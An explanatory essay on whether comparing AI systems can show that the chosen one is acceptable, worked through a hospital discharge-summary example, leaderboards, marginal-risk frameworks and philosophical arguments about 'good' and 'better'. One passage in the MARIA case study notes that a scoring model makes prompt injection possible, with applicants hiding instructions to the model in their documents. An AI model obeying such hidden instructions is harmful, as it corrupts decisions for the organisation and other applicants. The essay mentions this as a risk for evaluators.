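# Whether comparing AI systems can show that the chosen one is acceptable

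## What comparing AI systems means, and what accepting one means

Organisations often choose an AI system by comparing several and picking the one that does best. Whether the chosen system is acceptable, meaning good enough and safe enough for the work it will do, is a separate question. A comparative evaluation ranks systems or measures the differences between them, while an absolute evaluation measures a system's own level on some scale, such as its rate of serious errors. People disagree about how far a comparative result can justify accepting a system.

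A hospital network wants software to write discharge summaries. A patient's family doctor reads these to learn what happened in hospital and what has to happen next. The network tests three tools and counts serious errors, such as a missing allergy or a wrong dose. Tool A makes 4 per 1,000 summaries, Tool B makes 9 and Tool C makes 15. The network's staff, who write the summaries now, make 6. The network has also proposed a limit of 1 per 1,000, which stands in here for whatever limit a sound method would produce.

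Tool A is the best of the three tools. It also beats the staff, by 2 errors per 1,000. And it makes four times as many serious errors as the limit allows. The network therefore has three separate questions to answer:

- Which candidate is best? The answer depends only on the candidate set, that is, the systems the network actually compared.
- Does the best candidate beat using none of them? Here the comparison is with the no-deployment option, the choice to keep the present arrangement.
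- Does the best candidate meet the threshold, the level a system must reach, or the risk it must stay under, to count as acceptable?

The staff also exceed the limit, at 6 against a maximum of 1, so rejecting all three tools would leave patients with something worse than Tool A. The network cannot assume that present practice is sound because it is familiar. According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, more than fifteen years of research have found that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete, late or missing a workable plan for follow-up care.

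Studies of clinical documents show that which AI system is better and whether it is acceptable are separate questions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared two large language models (AI models that produce text) with physicians at writing ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 did better than DeepSeek, averaging 2.31 errors per record against 2.56, but the physicians averaged 1.38. Comparing more systems does not guarantee a better outcome either. HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) describes a trial of 11 AI note-taking tools against 18 human note takers, in which the human notes scored higher on all five test cases.

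In London, by contrast, AI did better than present practice. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which physicians checked 1,294 discharge summaries against the full patient records. They gave 26.2% of the AI summaries a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 45.1% of the summaries written by clinicians. The AI's advantage is large, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether a hospital should tolerate such scores on a quarter of its summaries. That also requires a premise about what makes a rate tolerable.

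### Why the best of a set can still be unacceptable

The hospital's figures illustrate why being the best tool does not logically imply being acceptable. If every tool made 3.5 fewer serious errors per 1,000, or 10 more, the tools would rank in the same order. But if the staff's error rate and the limit stayed the same, the change could affect whether the best tool was acceptable.

| Case | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Best tool | Does it beat the staff (6)? | Is it within the limit (1)? |
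|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 4 | 9 | 15 | A | Yes | No |
| Every tool 3.5 lower | 0.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 | A | Yes | Yes |
| Every tool 10 higher | 14 | 19 | 25 | A | No | No |

The order of the tools is the same in every row, but the other two answers change. If two tools have error rates *a* and *b*, adding the same amount *c* to both leaves the gap between them unchanged, because (*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*. But it changes the first tool's distance from the limit *L*, from *a* − *L* to (*a* + *c*) − *L*.

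Knowing the exact gaps between tools helps no more than knowing their ranking. In all three rows, Tool A makes 5 fewer errors than Tool B, and Tool B makes 6 fewer than Tool C, yet the right verdict on Tool A differs from row to row. So no rule that uses only the order or the gaps can give the right verdict every time.

In general, neither beating the staff nor meeting the limit guarantees the other. The staff make 6 errors, so any tool that meets the limit of 1 also beats them. But if the limit were 8, a tool that made 7 errors would meet it and still do worse than the staff.

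All this assumes that the limit stays the same when the error rates change. People who think the limit should depend on what is available will reject that assumption, and much of the disagreement about acceptability is over whether they are right.

The same cancelling appears in research on how far published rankings can be trusted. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined rankings of AI agents, systems that use software to carry out multi-step tasks. Their formula for a ranking's reliability leaves out any condition that raises or lowers all models equally, because "shifting every model equally does not change their ordering". Such a shift does change every score, so they warn that an evaluation can rank deployed systems reliably without producing reliable absolute scores.

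### The main forms of evaluation

In a side-by-side preference vote, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Huyen explains the appeal of such votes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* with the example of a listener who could not give a song a score but can still tell which of two songs she likes more. Arena, a public website, shows its users answers from anonymous models and converts their votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. These ratings have no fixed zero, so a rating alone does not show how good a model is.

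Sometimes information about the level of quality is lost even earlier, when the vote is recorded. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) let people who compared two voice assistants choose "Both Good" or "Both Bad", but scored either answer as a tie worth 0.5, so two good replies affect the ranking in the same way as two bad ones.

The system people prefer is also not necessarily safer. According to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*, physicians at Stony Brook University compared AI and human summaries of 60 long hospital stays and preferred the AI version in 95% of them. Both kinds contained errors, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how severe or how likely the resulting harm would be. Huyen favours comparative evaluation for many purposes, but thinks users' preferences should not decide questions that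 have a correct answer, such as whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours.

A leaderboard is a table that ranks systems by a score, whatever the score's source. In Arena's general table for the last full week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), where the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 published these figures, adds that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and does not test absolute ability. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a study of a clinical AI system, similarly objects that such rankings are "fundamentally comparative and aggregate" and do not show whether a given user in a given setting will accept a given response.

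A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking the answers. HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI, runs the code that a model writes against test cases, and a model that solves half the problems scores 50%. That score doesn't depend on how any other model performs, so it is an absolute evaluation (Huyen's word is "pointwise"). But the score is on the benchmark's own scale, and a programming score can't be converted into a rate of serious errors in discharge summaries.

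Pass/fail tests start from a requirement. *Can AI Judge You?*, a 2026 audit of AI hiring systems, includes the requirement that removing relevant evidence from a job application should not improve the system's assessment of the applicant, and adding relevant evidence should not worsen it. A system that breaks this rule fails, however other systems perform. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators identify failures that are unacceptable regardless of overall performance, then fix and retest until they have resolved them. Where an absolute threshold is hard to define, the institute suggests comparing the system with earlier versions, human performance or similar systems.

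A risk estimate combines how often something goes wrong with how bad the consequences are. To estimate the risk from Tool A's 4 errors per 1,000, the network would also need to know how many of those errors get past the doctors and pharmacists who read the summaries, and how they affect patients. If readers caught nine errors in ten, 0.4 per 1,000 would get through. A limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to the errors in the documents or to the harm they cause.

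An evaluator can always turn absolute results on a shared scale into a comparison, as the hospital did when it ranked three error rates. But nobody can work out the rates from the ranking alone.

### A model and the system around it

Public leaderboards often rank models, but a hospital installs a system. The model is the trained core that produces the text. The system is the model together with its instructions, its access to patient records, its filters and any other software it can operate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute illustrates the difference with invented information, which may be a false historical fact in a general-purpose model or a refund policy the company never had in a customer-service chatbot. The institute adds that a high leaderboard rank does not guarantee that a model is fit for deployment, because it may fail once developers connect it to specialist data, safeguards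 and longer workflows.

Hardy and colleagues measured how much the software around a model, which they call a scaffold, matters for rankings. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that more of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Across benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A hospital that buys a tool because it uses a highly ranked model may therefore not be buying the best tool.

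Whether a system is acceptable also depends on how it will be used. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a tool inside the record system of a Dutch hospital. Blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, and the median score was 14 out of 15 for both the AI and the physicians. Both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries in routine care, and 85.3% of the AI's. The researchers had switched off editing for the test so that they could judge the AI's unedited text. In the hospital's live version, physicians must review and edit each draft. A hospital could therefore reject the tool for writing summaries unsupervised but accept the same software for drafting summaries that physicians then check.

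*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial using simulated cases, compared clinicians working with a language model, clinicians working alone, and the model alone. Clinicians working with the model produced the best discharge summaries, with a mean of 7.8 out of 10 for overall quality. The model alone scored lowest on most aspects of quality, but about the same as clinicians working alone on possible harm.

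The figure of 4 per 1,000 applies to Tool A as this network has set it up, with its own records and patients, and whatever checking its doctors do. Another hospital could get a different figure from the same product, and could have good reason to set a different limit. Evaluating the model alone therefore can't show that a system is acceptable for a particular use.

### Who has to decide, and three views of the decision

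Buyers face the question most often. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) describes a registry, published in January 2026, of 19 suppliers of AI note-taking tools who certify for themselves that they comply with standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection. Entry to the registry works as a pass/fail test that relies on the suppliers' own word, and individual NHS bodies then compare the suppliers and do their own buying. Computer Weekly's *Oracle readies AI note-taker for NHS* reports that several hospital trusts piloted an Oracle tool and decided to deploy it more broadly, although it did not appear to be on the registry.

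Regulators decide whether anyone may sell or use a product, often with no alternatives to compare it with. Developers deciding whether to release a system can usually compare it with its predecessor and their competitors' products.

All of them need some account of what a comparison can establish, and there are three main views. The first is that a system is acceptable when no available option is better, including deploying nothing, so Tool A is acceptable. The second is that acceptability requires a limit set independently of the candidates, so Tool A, at four times the limit, fails however poor its rivals are. The third is that comparison with a reference system already judged acceptable is enough, so the verdict on Tool A depends on whether anyone has properly accepted the staff's 6 errors per 1,000, or some other system's record, as good enough.

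## The view that acceptability is itself a comparison

A hospital network that installs Tool A takes on its 4 serious errors per 1,000 summaries together with its price, the hours it saves doctors and everything else that comes with it. The network would have no reason to take on the errors alone. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) based their account on the argument that people accept options, along with the risks those options carry. They made it in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that led to the 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*.

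Anyone who has to deal with a hazard must choose between courses of action, one of which is to carry on as before. A sensible person weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each course as well as its risks. The best course may not be the safest, since a large enough benefit can outweigh a larger risk. The risk people end up with is the risk of the course they chose, and it would have been different if they had had other options, known more about the consequences or weighed them differently. So nobody can name a level of risk that is acceptable in general, because acceptability depends on the alternatives. When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the health risks that Americans face and the standards that various institutions had set, it similarly could identify no fixed level of risk as acceptable in all cases.

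For Fischhoff and colleagues, acceptability depends on how an option compares with the others available, so the verdict on Tool A can change while the tool stays the same. Tool A is the best option now, but if a vendor releases a fourth tool next year at the same price and with 2 errors per 1,000, Tool A stops being acceptable. That will seem strange to anyone who thinks of acceptability as a property of the tool, like its speed.

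They also warned that choosing an option does not make its risk acceptable in any absolute sense, which people who use their argument tend to forget. A driver who takes an icy road to an emergency department because it is the best route available is not approving of the risk of driving on ice.

### Why a full ranking seems to make a threshold unnecessary

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, gives the argument a sharper form. Call the hospital's options A, B, C and N, where N is the no-deployment option. For each option *x*, the network lists the outcomes that might follow, multiplies the value *v* of each outcome by its probability *p*, and adds up the results:

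*V*(*x*) = Σ *p*(outcome given *x*) × *v*(outcome)

The network should then choose the option with the highest *V*. Suppose someone adds a rule that forbids any option whose *V* is below a threshold *T*. If the top option meets the threshold, the rule doesn't change the choice. If it doesn't, no other option does either, because none has a higher *V*, so the rule forbids everything the network could do, including carrying on as before.

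People who apply a threshold usually exempt the present arrangement from it. They reject Tool A for exceeding the limit and go back to staff who exceed it by more. If errors are all that matters, this is a mistake, because patients get 60 serious errors per 10,000 summaries instead of 40. Applying a threshold to a complete ranking therefore either changes nothing or leads to a worse choice.

The reasoning is valid, but the ranking must include N. If the network had tested only Tools B and C, B would have come first with 9 errors, and installing it would have led to 3 more errors per 1,000 than the staff already make. The ranking must also count all the consequences, because serious errors differ in how much harm they do. For example, a wrong dose that looks plausible may get past a reader who would have noticed a blank. If Tool A's average error did more than 1.5 times as much harm as the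 staff's, N would rank above A, since 4 × 1.5 = 6.

Ranking options also requires weighing their consequences against one another. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, uses the example of two knives, one sharper and the other with a better handle. If sharpness matters more, the sharper knife is better, and if the two qualities matter equally, the knives may be equally good. But it can also be impossible to combine the qualities into an overall verdict. A hospital could face the same difficulty with a tool that omits fewer facts than the staff do but invents more. If nobody can justify a way to weigh omissions against inventions, no option ranks first, and the decision-theoretic argument does not apply.

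Thresholds may still be useful as a policy. If vendors know that the network will refuse any tool that makes more than 1 error per 1,000, they have a reason to build one that meets the limit. A calculation about a single purchase leaves out this incentive. Supporters of the comparative view can consistently accept this point, because they would defend the policy as having better consequences than buying whatever is currently best. On their view, the limit would be a means of getting better options, and the network should drop it if vendors ignored it.

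### Whether "good" means anything more than "better"

A more ambitious argument for the comparative view concerns the meaning of evaluative words. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that "there is nothing more to goodness than betterness". In his sense, a property is reducible to its comparative if every statement that mentions the property means the same as some statement that mentions only the comparative. Width fails this test because it has an absolute zero, so "An electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower than an electron. Broome thinks goodness has no such zero of its own.

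When people call something good without mentioning a comparison, he says, the context supplies an obvious standard. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. For actions and events, the standard is generally what would otherwise have happened.

Sometimes the standard is not among the things that people have ranked. Someone who knew only how human lives rank against each other would not know whether it was good that a particular life was lived. To find out, they would have to compare a world that contains the life with one that does not. Broome counts this as a comparison too, though a wider one. Likewise, the hospital has to go beyond ranking its three tools and compare having a tool with having none.

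Broome argues that we cannot simply define the zero of goodness as the value of an empty life, one containing nothing good or bad, because people can still sensibly ask whether it would have been better if that life had never been lived. Similarly, error counts have a natural zero, but it does not determine how many errors are acceptable.

Broome thinks the question of whether it is terrible to die at 82 is almost empty once we have said that it is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81. A supporter of the comparative view can treat Tool A the same way. On this view, someone who knows how the tool's error rate compares with the staff's and with the proposed limit, and still asks whether the tool is acceptable, has simply not said what to compare it with.

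Philosophers disagree about whether the reduction works. Erik Carlson sides with Broome, and in *‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’* (2014) he offered new definitions of words like "good" in terms of relations like "better". Johan Gustafsson criticized this kind of definition in *Neither ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’ nor ‘Better’ in Terms of ‘Good’* (2014). He pointed out that it makes a thing good if it is better than some point of indifference, and argued that "better" alone cannot fix that point without ruling out some reasonable theories of value. Carlson claimed that his definitions avoid the problem, but Gustafsson replied in *Still Not ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’* (2016) that they do not.

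A simple definition shows the kind of trouble he has in mind. Suppose a thing is neutral if its existence is neither better nor worse than its absence, and good if it is better than something neutral. If a theory holds that everything is at least slightly good or slightly bad, then nothing is neutral on that theory, so by this definition nothing is good either. The theory may be false, but a definition shouldn't refute it. Rast, who thinks a value relation can define "good", accepts that the exact definition depends on whether neutral and incomparable things are possible.

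A different objection is that "better" does not imply "good". Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, observes that burning a thumb is better than burning a whole hand but is still bad. Broome can agree, because the obvious standard for a burnt thumb is a thumb with no burn. But the example shows why the choice of standard matters. A burnt thumb is an improvement on a burnt hand, and a vendor with a mediocre product will prefer to have it compared with something worse.

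Less of this carries over to "acceptable" than either side might hope. Even if Broome is right, someone who believes in a fixed limit can restate it as a comparison by saying that an acceptable tool is one at least as good as an imaginary tool that makes 1 error per 1,000. Broome's thesis is equally compatible with that standard and with the staff's rate of 6. The comparative view of acceptability therefore also needs the claim that the right standard is always an option the chooser could take. Broome's remark about actions gives that claim some support, since installing a tool is an action and the staff's work is what would otherwise have happened. If Gustafsson is right, a complete list of comparisons might not settle where "good" begins, but the hospital could still use the list to choose between A and N.

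Linguistics offers a more modest lesson. Words like "tall" apply relative to a standard or a group that the context supplies. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel, 2018) gives the example of Sally, who is tall for a kindergarten child, and Muggsy Bogues, a professional basketball player who is taller than Sally but not tall for his league. Nebel argues that within one context, however, if one thing is tall and a second is taller, the second is tall too. He calls this rule monotonicity. If "acceptable" behaves the same way, and "better" means better for the same use, the network can use a ranking to extend a verdict on one tool to others. If it establishes that Tool B is acceptable for drafting summaries that doctors check, Tool A must be acceptable for that too. If it establishes that Tool A is not acceptable, neither are B and C. But the network has to base its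 first verdict on something other than the ranking.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the risk a system adds relative to a stated baseline, is the practical counterpart of the comparative view. It became prominent in AI policy through a dispute over open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run and alter them. Some people feared that such models would help criminals write malware or terrorists make biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that much of this discussion lacked a baseline. A model's explanation of something dangerous adds little risk if a web search turns up an equally good one.

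Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst describes the threat, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society can defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Considering the models and tools of early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. An analyst has to repeat an estimate of marginal risk when either the model or the baseline changes.

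The rationale is that a developer should not be blamed for danger that withholding its model would not prevent. In the hospital, the marginal risk of Tool A relative to the staff is 4 − 6 = −2 serious errors per 1,000, so the tool reduces risk. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and a developer who compares its model with competitors' products will often get a different answer from one who compares it with a world without the technology.

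The difference in risk between two options can also be easier to measure than the risk of either one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, bases its case for marginal risk mainly on this practical advantage. An absolute measurement needs a ground truth, meaning a record of the correct answers or the real outcomes, and organisations often have none. Some outcomes are unknowable. A court cannot learn what a defendant it kept in jail would have done on bail. Others become known too late, as when an approved supplier is found years later to be a fraud. Three experts could judge a research paper reliably if each spent five hours on it, but no conference can arrange that for every submission. Some organisations could check their staff's accuracy but prefer not to.

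Chen and colleagues define marginal risk as Δ*R* = *R*(new) − *R*(baseline), where *R* is a list of separate quantities that includes safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. A positive difference means added risk. Because *R* is a list, a new system will often do better on some items and worse on others. In their framework, one system dominates another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise, they say, evaluators should mark the two as incomparable and state what further tests or assumptions might decide between them.

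Almost any software that replaces a person brings some weakness the person did not have, so a comparison that includes security will seldom find the software at least as good as the person on every dimension. Evaluators can instead combine the dimensions using weights, but then someone has to justify the weights.

### What MARIA measures in place of risk

Without a ground truth, evaluators need something else to compare. MARIA offers three kinds of test, and evaluators may use any or all of them.

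Tests of predictability examine how steady a system is. Evaluators give it the same input many times, reword or reorder the input, and change its settings gradually to see whether its behaviour also changes gradually. They check whether it expresses more doubt, or declines to answer, as cases become more ambiguous. They can also compare the answers of several copies or several independent systems. Chen and colleagues treat a more consistent system as less risky. Consistency helps the people who work with a tool, because they can learn where it goes wrong, but a consistent tool can still be risky, for example if it always leaves out the patient's allergies.

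Capability tests cover the underlying model's benchmark scores and the whole system's performance, including its success rate, its speed and how often it agrees with human reviewers. The results are hard to read as measures of risk because a higher score could count for or against the tool. A more capable tool should do its job better, but Chen and colleagues also assume that greater capability, if uncontrolled, brings greater potential for harm. Some of the measures they list, such as accuracy, also normally require correct answers, which the framework assumes nobody has.

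The third kind, which they call interaction dominance, sets two systems against each other in games with automatic scoring. In a persuasion duel, a system scores by shifting its opponent's stated beliefs and loses points if it shifts its own without good reason. A second game rewards predicting the opponent's next move accurately and producing new counterarguments. In a third, a system has to communicate something clearly and faithfully in very few words, which, unlike the persuasion duel, is at least related to writing discharge summaries. Chen and colleagues require the rules for winning to be relevant to the risk in question, and for much clinical work such a game would be hard to devise.

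Their case study concerns an organisation that scores written applications. Two people mark each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if the weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The team wanted to replace one of the two with a language model. It ran the model ten times on each application and also gave it reworded and reordered versions. Both the people and the model gave stable scores, but at systematically different levels, and the model was slightly more sensitive to changes in the input. A person and the model agreed moderately well, though generally less than two people did. The number of cases that needed a third reviewer changed, and there were signs of a mild shift in favour of large suppliers. The new arrangement was faster but made prompt injection possible, in which an applicant hides instructions to the model in the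 documents.

This is useful to a manager because it shows that a team without ground truth can still find where a new process departs from the old one, and so where to look more closely. It does not show that the new process is safer or riskier overall. Chen and colleagues report their findings without figures, carried out only the first two of the framework's four phases, and ran none of the games. The agreement may also be lower because the model judged the applications badly or because it avoided a bias that the human reviewers share, and only ground truth could show which.

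The study also assumes much of what a buyer would want to know. Its premises include that the two-person system has tolerable levels of risk and that the model introduces no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. But prompt injection is a new kind of risk, and the study does not measure its size. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that organisations accept their existing processes because nothing has gone badly wrong or because no better alternative exists. The hospital has less excuse for relying on such premises, because it can check summaries against patients' records, as the London study did, and so measure levels as well as differences.

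### Bad baselines, missing options and other people's risks

Suppose the staff made 40 serious errors per 1,000 summaries and the best tool made 35. On the comparative view, the network should choose the tool, though many people would protest that both figures are intolerable. Supporters of the view can reply, with good reason, that refusing the tool would leave patients with 40. If 35 is intolerable, the network should look for better options, such as more staff, a second check or a simpler form, and add them to the comparison. If all of them are worse, the tool is the right choice and nobody benefits from calling it unacceptable.

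This view is hard to fault as advice about what to do, but people also use the word "acceptable" to judge whether they can stop worrying and whether patients have grounds for complaint. Supporters can treat "install the tool and keep looking" as a different option from "install the tool and stop", and rank it higher. But they have no way to say that the best option is still disgraceful. "Preferable" would be a more honest word for their verdict, and it would fit Fischhoff and colleagues' warning.

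A more ordinary problem is that the comparison may leave out a good option. Suppose a pharmacist's check would cut the staff's serious errors from 6 to 2 per 1,000 summaries, but nobody thought to include it. Tool A would then come out best even though the check is better. Supporters answer that the list of options is at fault, and that looking for more options is itself an option with benefits and drawbacks. If the network writes 5,000 summaries a month, each month spent looking instead of using Tool A leads to 10 more serious errors, or 30 over a three-month search. If the search finds an arrangement with 2 errors per 1,000, the network avoids 10 errors a month compared with Tool A, which offsets those 30 after three months of use. It would do better still to install Tool A at once and search while using it, provided the contract lets it leave.

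The reply works when the person who draws up the list of options wants the best result. A manager who has already settled on a product can leave the pharmacist off the list and still rank the remaining options correctly. Outsiders can't detect the omission from the ranking alone, so they also need to know how the list was drawn up.

The view is hardest to defend when some people choose the system and others bear the risk. The hospital saves doctors' time while patients suffer from the errors, so a ranking based on the hospital's interests could favour a tool that makes patients worse off. Supporters can easily answer this part of the objection by saying that the ranking should cover consequences for everybody, so one that leaves out patients has been done badly.

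But counting everybody does not settle how the risk should be shared. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have long and complicated histories, and the staff make errors at the same rate for them as for everyone else. Tool A might make 2 of its 4 errors among these 100 patients and 2 among the other 900. Total errors would then fall from 6 to 4 per 1,000 patients, while the rate for the complicated cases would rise from 6 to 20 per 1,000. Those patients did not choose the tool, and they would bear more risk so that others could be safer.

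A supporter can respond by giving extra weight to the people who end up worse off, or by adding an option in which staff write the complicated summaries and the tool writes the rest. On these figures the second response works well, since it would bring the total down to 2.6. If the work can't be divided this way, the supporter has to rely on the extra weight. If that weight is moderate, a large enough benefit to the other 900 patients can still justify almost any risk to the 100. If it is so heavy that no benefit to others could outweigh the harm, the supporter has put a fixed limit back into the ranking.

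## The view that acceptability needs a limit fixed apart from the candidates

Some people think the decision should start with a fixed limit. The hospital network would decide how many serious errors it will tolerate and then check each tool against that number. Tool A, at four times the limit, would fail even if Tools B and C had never existed.

Such a limit can still come from a comparison; the network might take it from the record of the best-run hospitals. The view only rules out a limit that changes with the candidates. If a vendor brings out a fourth tool that makes 2 errors per 1,000, the ranking changes but the limit doesn't, so the new tool fails too.

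### The best of a bad lot

The clearest argument for the view comes from the philosophy of science. Scientists and detectives often reason by inference to the best explanation. They list possible explanations of some evidence, work out which is best and conclude that it is true. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that every explanation on the list may be false, in which case the winner is only the best of a bad lot, however skilled people are at comparing explanations.

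*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén 2017) illustrates this with an example. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in a wall, and some cheese disappears. The person considers an elaborate prank, hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life, but doesn't think of a mouse. The prank explains the evidence best of the three, but it is still very unlikely.

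Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, sets out the argument in order to attack it. The ranking premise is that scientists are very good at ranking theories by probability, so a true theory will probably come first if it is among those tested, but testing does not show how probable the top theory is. The no-privilege premise is that scientists have no reason to think the theories they come up with are likely to include a true one. If both premises hold, nobody ever has good reason to believe the top theory. Lipton compares such a belief to believing that Jones will win at the Olympics when all one knows is that he is the fastest miler in Britain.

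In the hospital example, the ranking premise would mean the network can rank the tools perfectly but cannot tell how good any of them is. The no-privilege premise would mean it has no reason to expect that any tool the vendors offered meets the limit. It would then have no reason to think the winner does.

Lipton thought that practical decisions require more than a ranking. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects has to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug. Researchers need the same kind of judgement to decide whether to develop their best theory or look for a better one.

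### Whether a ranking can supply the missing verdict

One remedy is to infer the best explanation only if it is also "sufficiently good". Lipton thought that adding this condition would describe the method more accurately. The condition plays the same role as the hospital's limit. According to Dellsén, many philosophers have followed Alan Musgrave, who proposed such a condition in 1988, but nobody has worked out what makes an explanation satisfactory. Doing so would require an absolute measure of each virtue of an explanation, such as simplicity, and a way to combine the measures.

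Lipton saw that asserting that scientists can make absolute judgements would not persuade anyone who doubted it, so he tried to show that people who can rank theories reliably can already make such judgements. A scientist can compare a theory with its negation. One of the two must be true, so a reliable ranker who puts the theory first knows that it is probably true. Dellsén objects that a negation usually explains nothing. If someone comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, a burglary would explain the scene, but the bare claim that there was no burglary would not. The burglary therefore ranks first by default, and any other story that accounts for the lock would rank above its own negation in the same way.

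The hospital can test whether Tool A is acceptable by comparing the claim that it makes at most 1 error per 1,000 with the claim that it makes more. Evidence can favour either claim. But this comparison doesn't involve the other tools, and the hospital can't state the two claims until it has a limit.

Lipton also argues from the way scientists use theories they already accept to rank new ones. If the accepted theories were mostly false, the rankings would go wrong, so scientists who rank reliably must have background theories that are roughly true. They arrived at those theories by listing and ranking too, so they must regularly put true theories on their lists, contrary to the no-privilege premise. Dellsén replies that "reliable" has two meanings. Scientists can reliably rank theories by how well the evidence supports them even when their background theories are false, because evidence can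 mislead, but they are not reliable at ranking theories by how close they are to the truth. For decades the evidence favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which was closer to the truth.

Lipton's argument does not apply to the hospital anyway. A pharmacist who counts wrong doses in summaries from three tools can rank the tools correctly even if all three are bad, because the pharmacist's competence does not depend on them. The argument would partly apply if the network used earlier AI systems as judges, since the ranking could then be no more reliable than those systems.

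Jonah Schupbach offered a different defence in 2014. As Dellsén reports it, a form of reasoning is not at fault when people apply it to bad material, just as logic is not at fault when someone starts from a false premise. Dellsén answers that in a bad lot the premises are true. The noises did occur, and the prank was the best of the three explanations, yet the conclusion is improbable. A vendor could borrow Schupbach's defence and say that the hospital's comparison was sound and only the candidates were poor. That may be true, but then winning the comparison is no evidence that a tool is safe.

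In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey argues that the objection defeats only careless versions of the inference. For example, someone who is angry with one flatmate might find a mess in the kitchen and blame him without considering the other. To rule out such cases, Davey requires an explanation to be the best of all those easily available, including any that a little calm thought or a nearby expert would supply. It must also be minimally plausible and significantly better than its rivals.

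Buyers would benefit from adopting these rules. For example, a hospital that leaves a pharmacist's check out of its comparison has not compared everything easily available. But Davey deliberately keeps his minimum low because, he says, a minimum high enough to justify belief by itself would make the inference redundant. Supporters of a fixed limit accept the equivalent for AI systems, that the limit determines which tools are acceptable and the ranking only helps the network choose among those that pass.

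Even after a careful search, people sometimes should not believe the best explanation. Davey imagines a search for Bigfoot in a forest that even experts know little about. After many searches by day and night, the best explanation for the lack of sightings seems to be that Bigfoot isn't there. Yet the forest has produced so many surprises that the searcher is not justified in believing this. Davey replies that the searcher is not justified in calling it the best explanation either, because a justified ranking is one that further evidence will probably not overturn.

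This reply doesn't help in the case of tools. Even if the network tested A, B and C on a million summaries and became as sure as possible that more evidence would not change their order, tool A would still make 4 errors per 1,000.

### How tools differ from theories

The bad-lot argument applies to AI systems in one respect, because someone can rank a limited list of systems perfectly even if every system on it is bad. But several parts of the argument change because scientists judge theories for truth, while buyers judge systems for fitness.

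At most one of several rival theories can be true, so evidence against one often supports another. But rival tools can all be fit for a job, or all unfit. Learning that Tool C is worse than expected gives the network no reason to think better of Tool A, although A's lead over C has grown. A ranking is therefore even weaker evidence that a tool is fit than that a theory is true.

The ranking premise is also false for the hospital, which can measure each tool's error rate by checking its summaries against the records. If the network knows only the order of the tools, it is because it chose a test that only ranks them.

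The no-privilege premise is weaker too. Vendors build tools to sell and know roughly what hospitals want, so the network has some reason to expect a decent tool on the list. The strength of that reason depends on what buyers check, because vendors will supply cheap tools that write fluently if hospitals look mainly at price and fluent prose.

Unlike truth, fitness also depends on the job, so the network needs one limit for drafts that doctors correct and another for summaries that nobody checks.

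A final difference, which favours the comparative view, is that a hospital has to keep producing discharge summaries, while a scientist who distrusts every theory can suspend judgement. Whoever or whatever writes the summaries will make errors at some rate. Dellsén suggests treating the best available explanation as a working hypothesis that guides further research, a proposal modest enough to avoid the objection. Adopting Tool A as a working arrangement is harder to defend, because its errors harm patients while the research continues.

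### Two ways to read a test score

Schools face the same choice when they mark pupils. In 1963 the American psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two kinds of measurement. A norm-referenced score ranks a pupil against other pupils, for instance in the top tenth of a year group. A criterion-referenced score shows whether the pupil can do a specified task, such as solving a quadratic equation, however many others can do it. A university with 100 places and 1,000 applicants needs norm-referenced scores, while a driving examiner needs criterion-referenced ones.

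A test's purpose also affects which tasks belong in it. A task that every candidate gets right can't help rank them, so the designer of a norm-referenced test has a reason to drop it. But if all three tools recorded every allergy correctly, the network would still want that result before it installed any of them.

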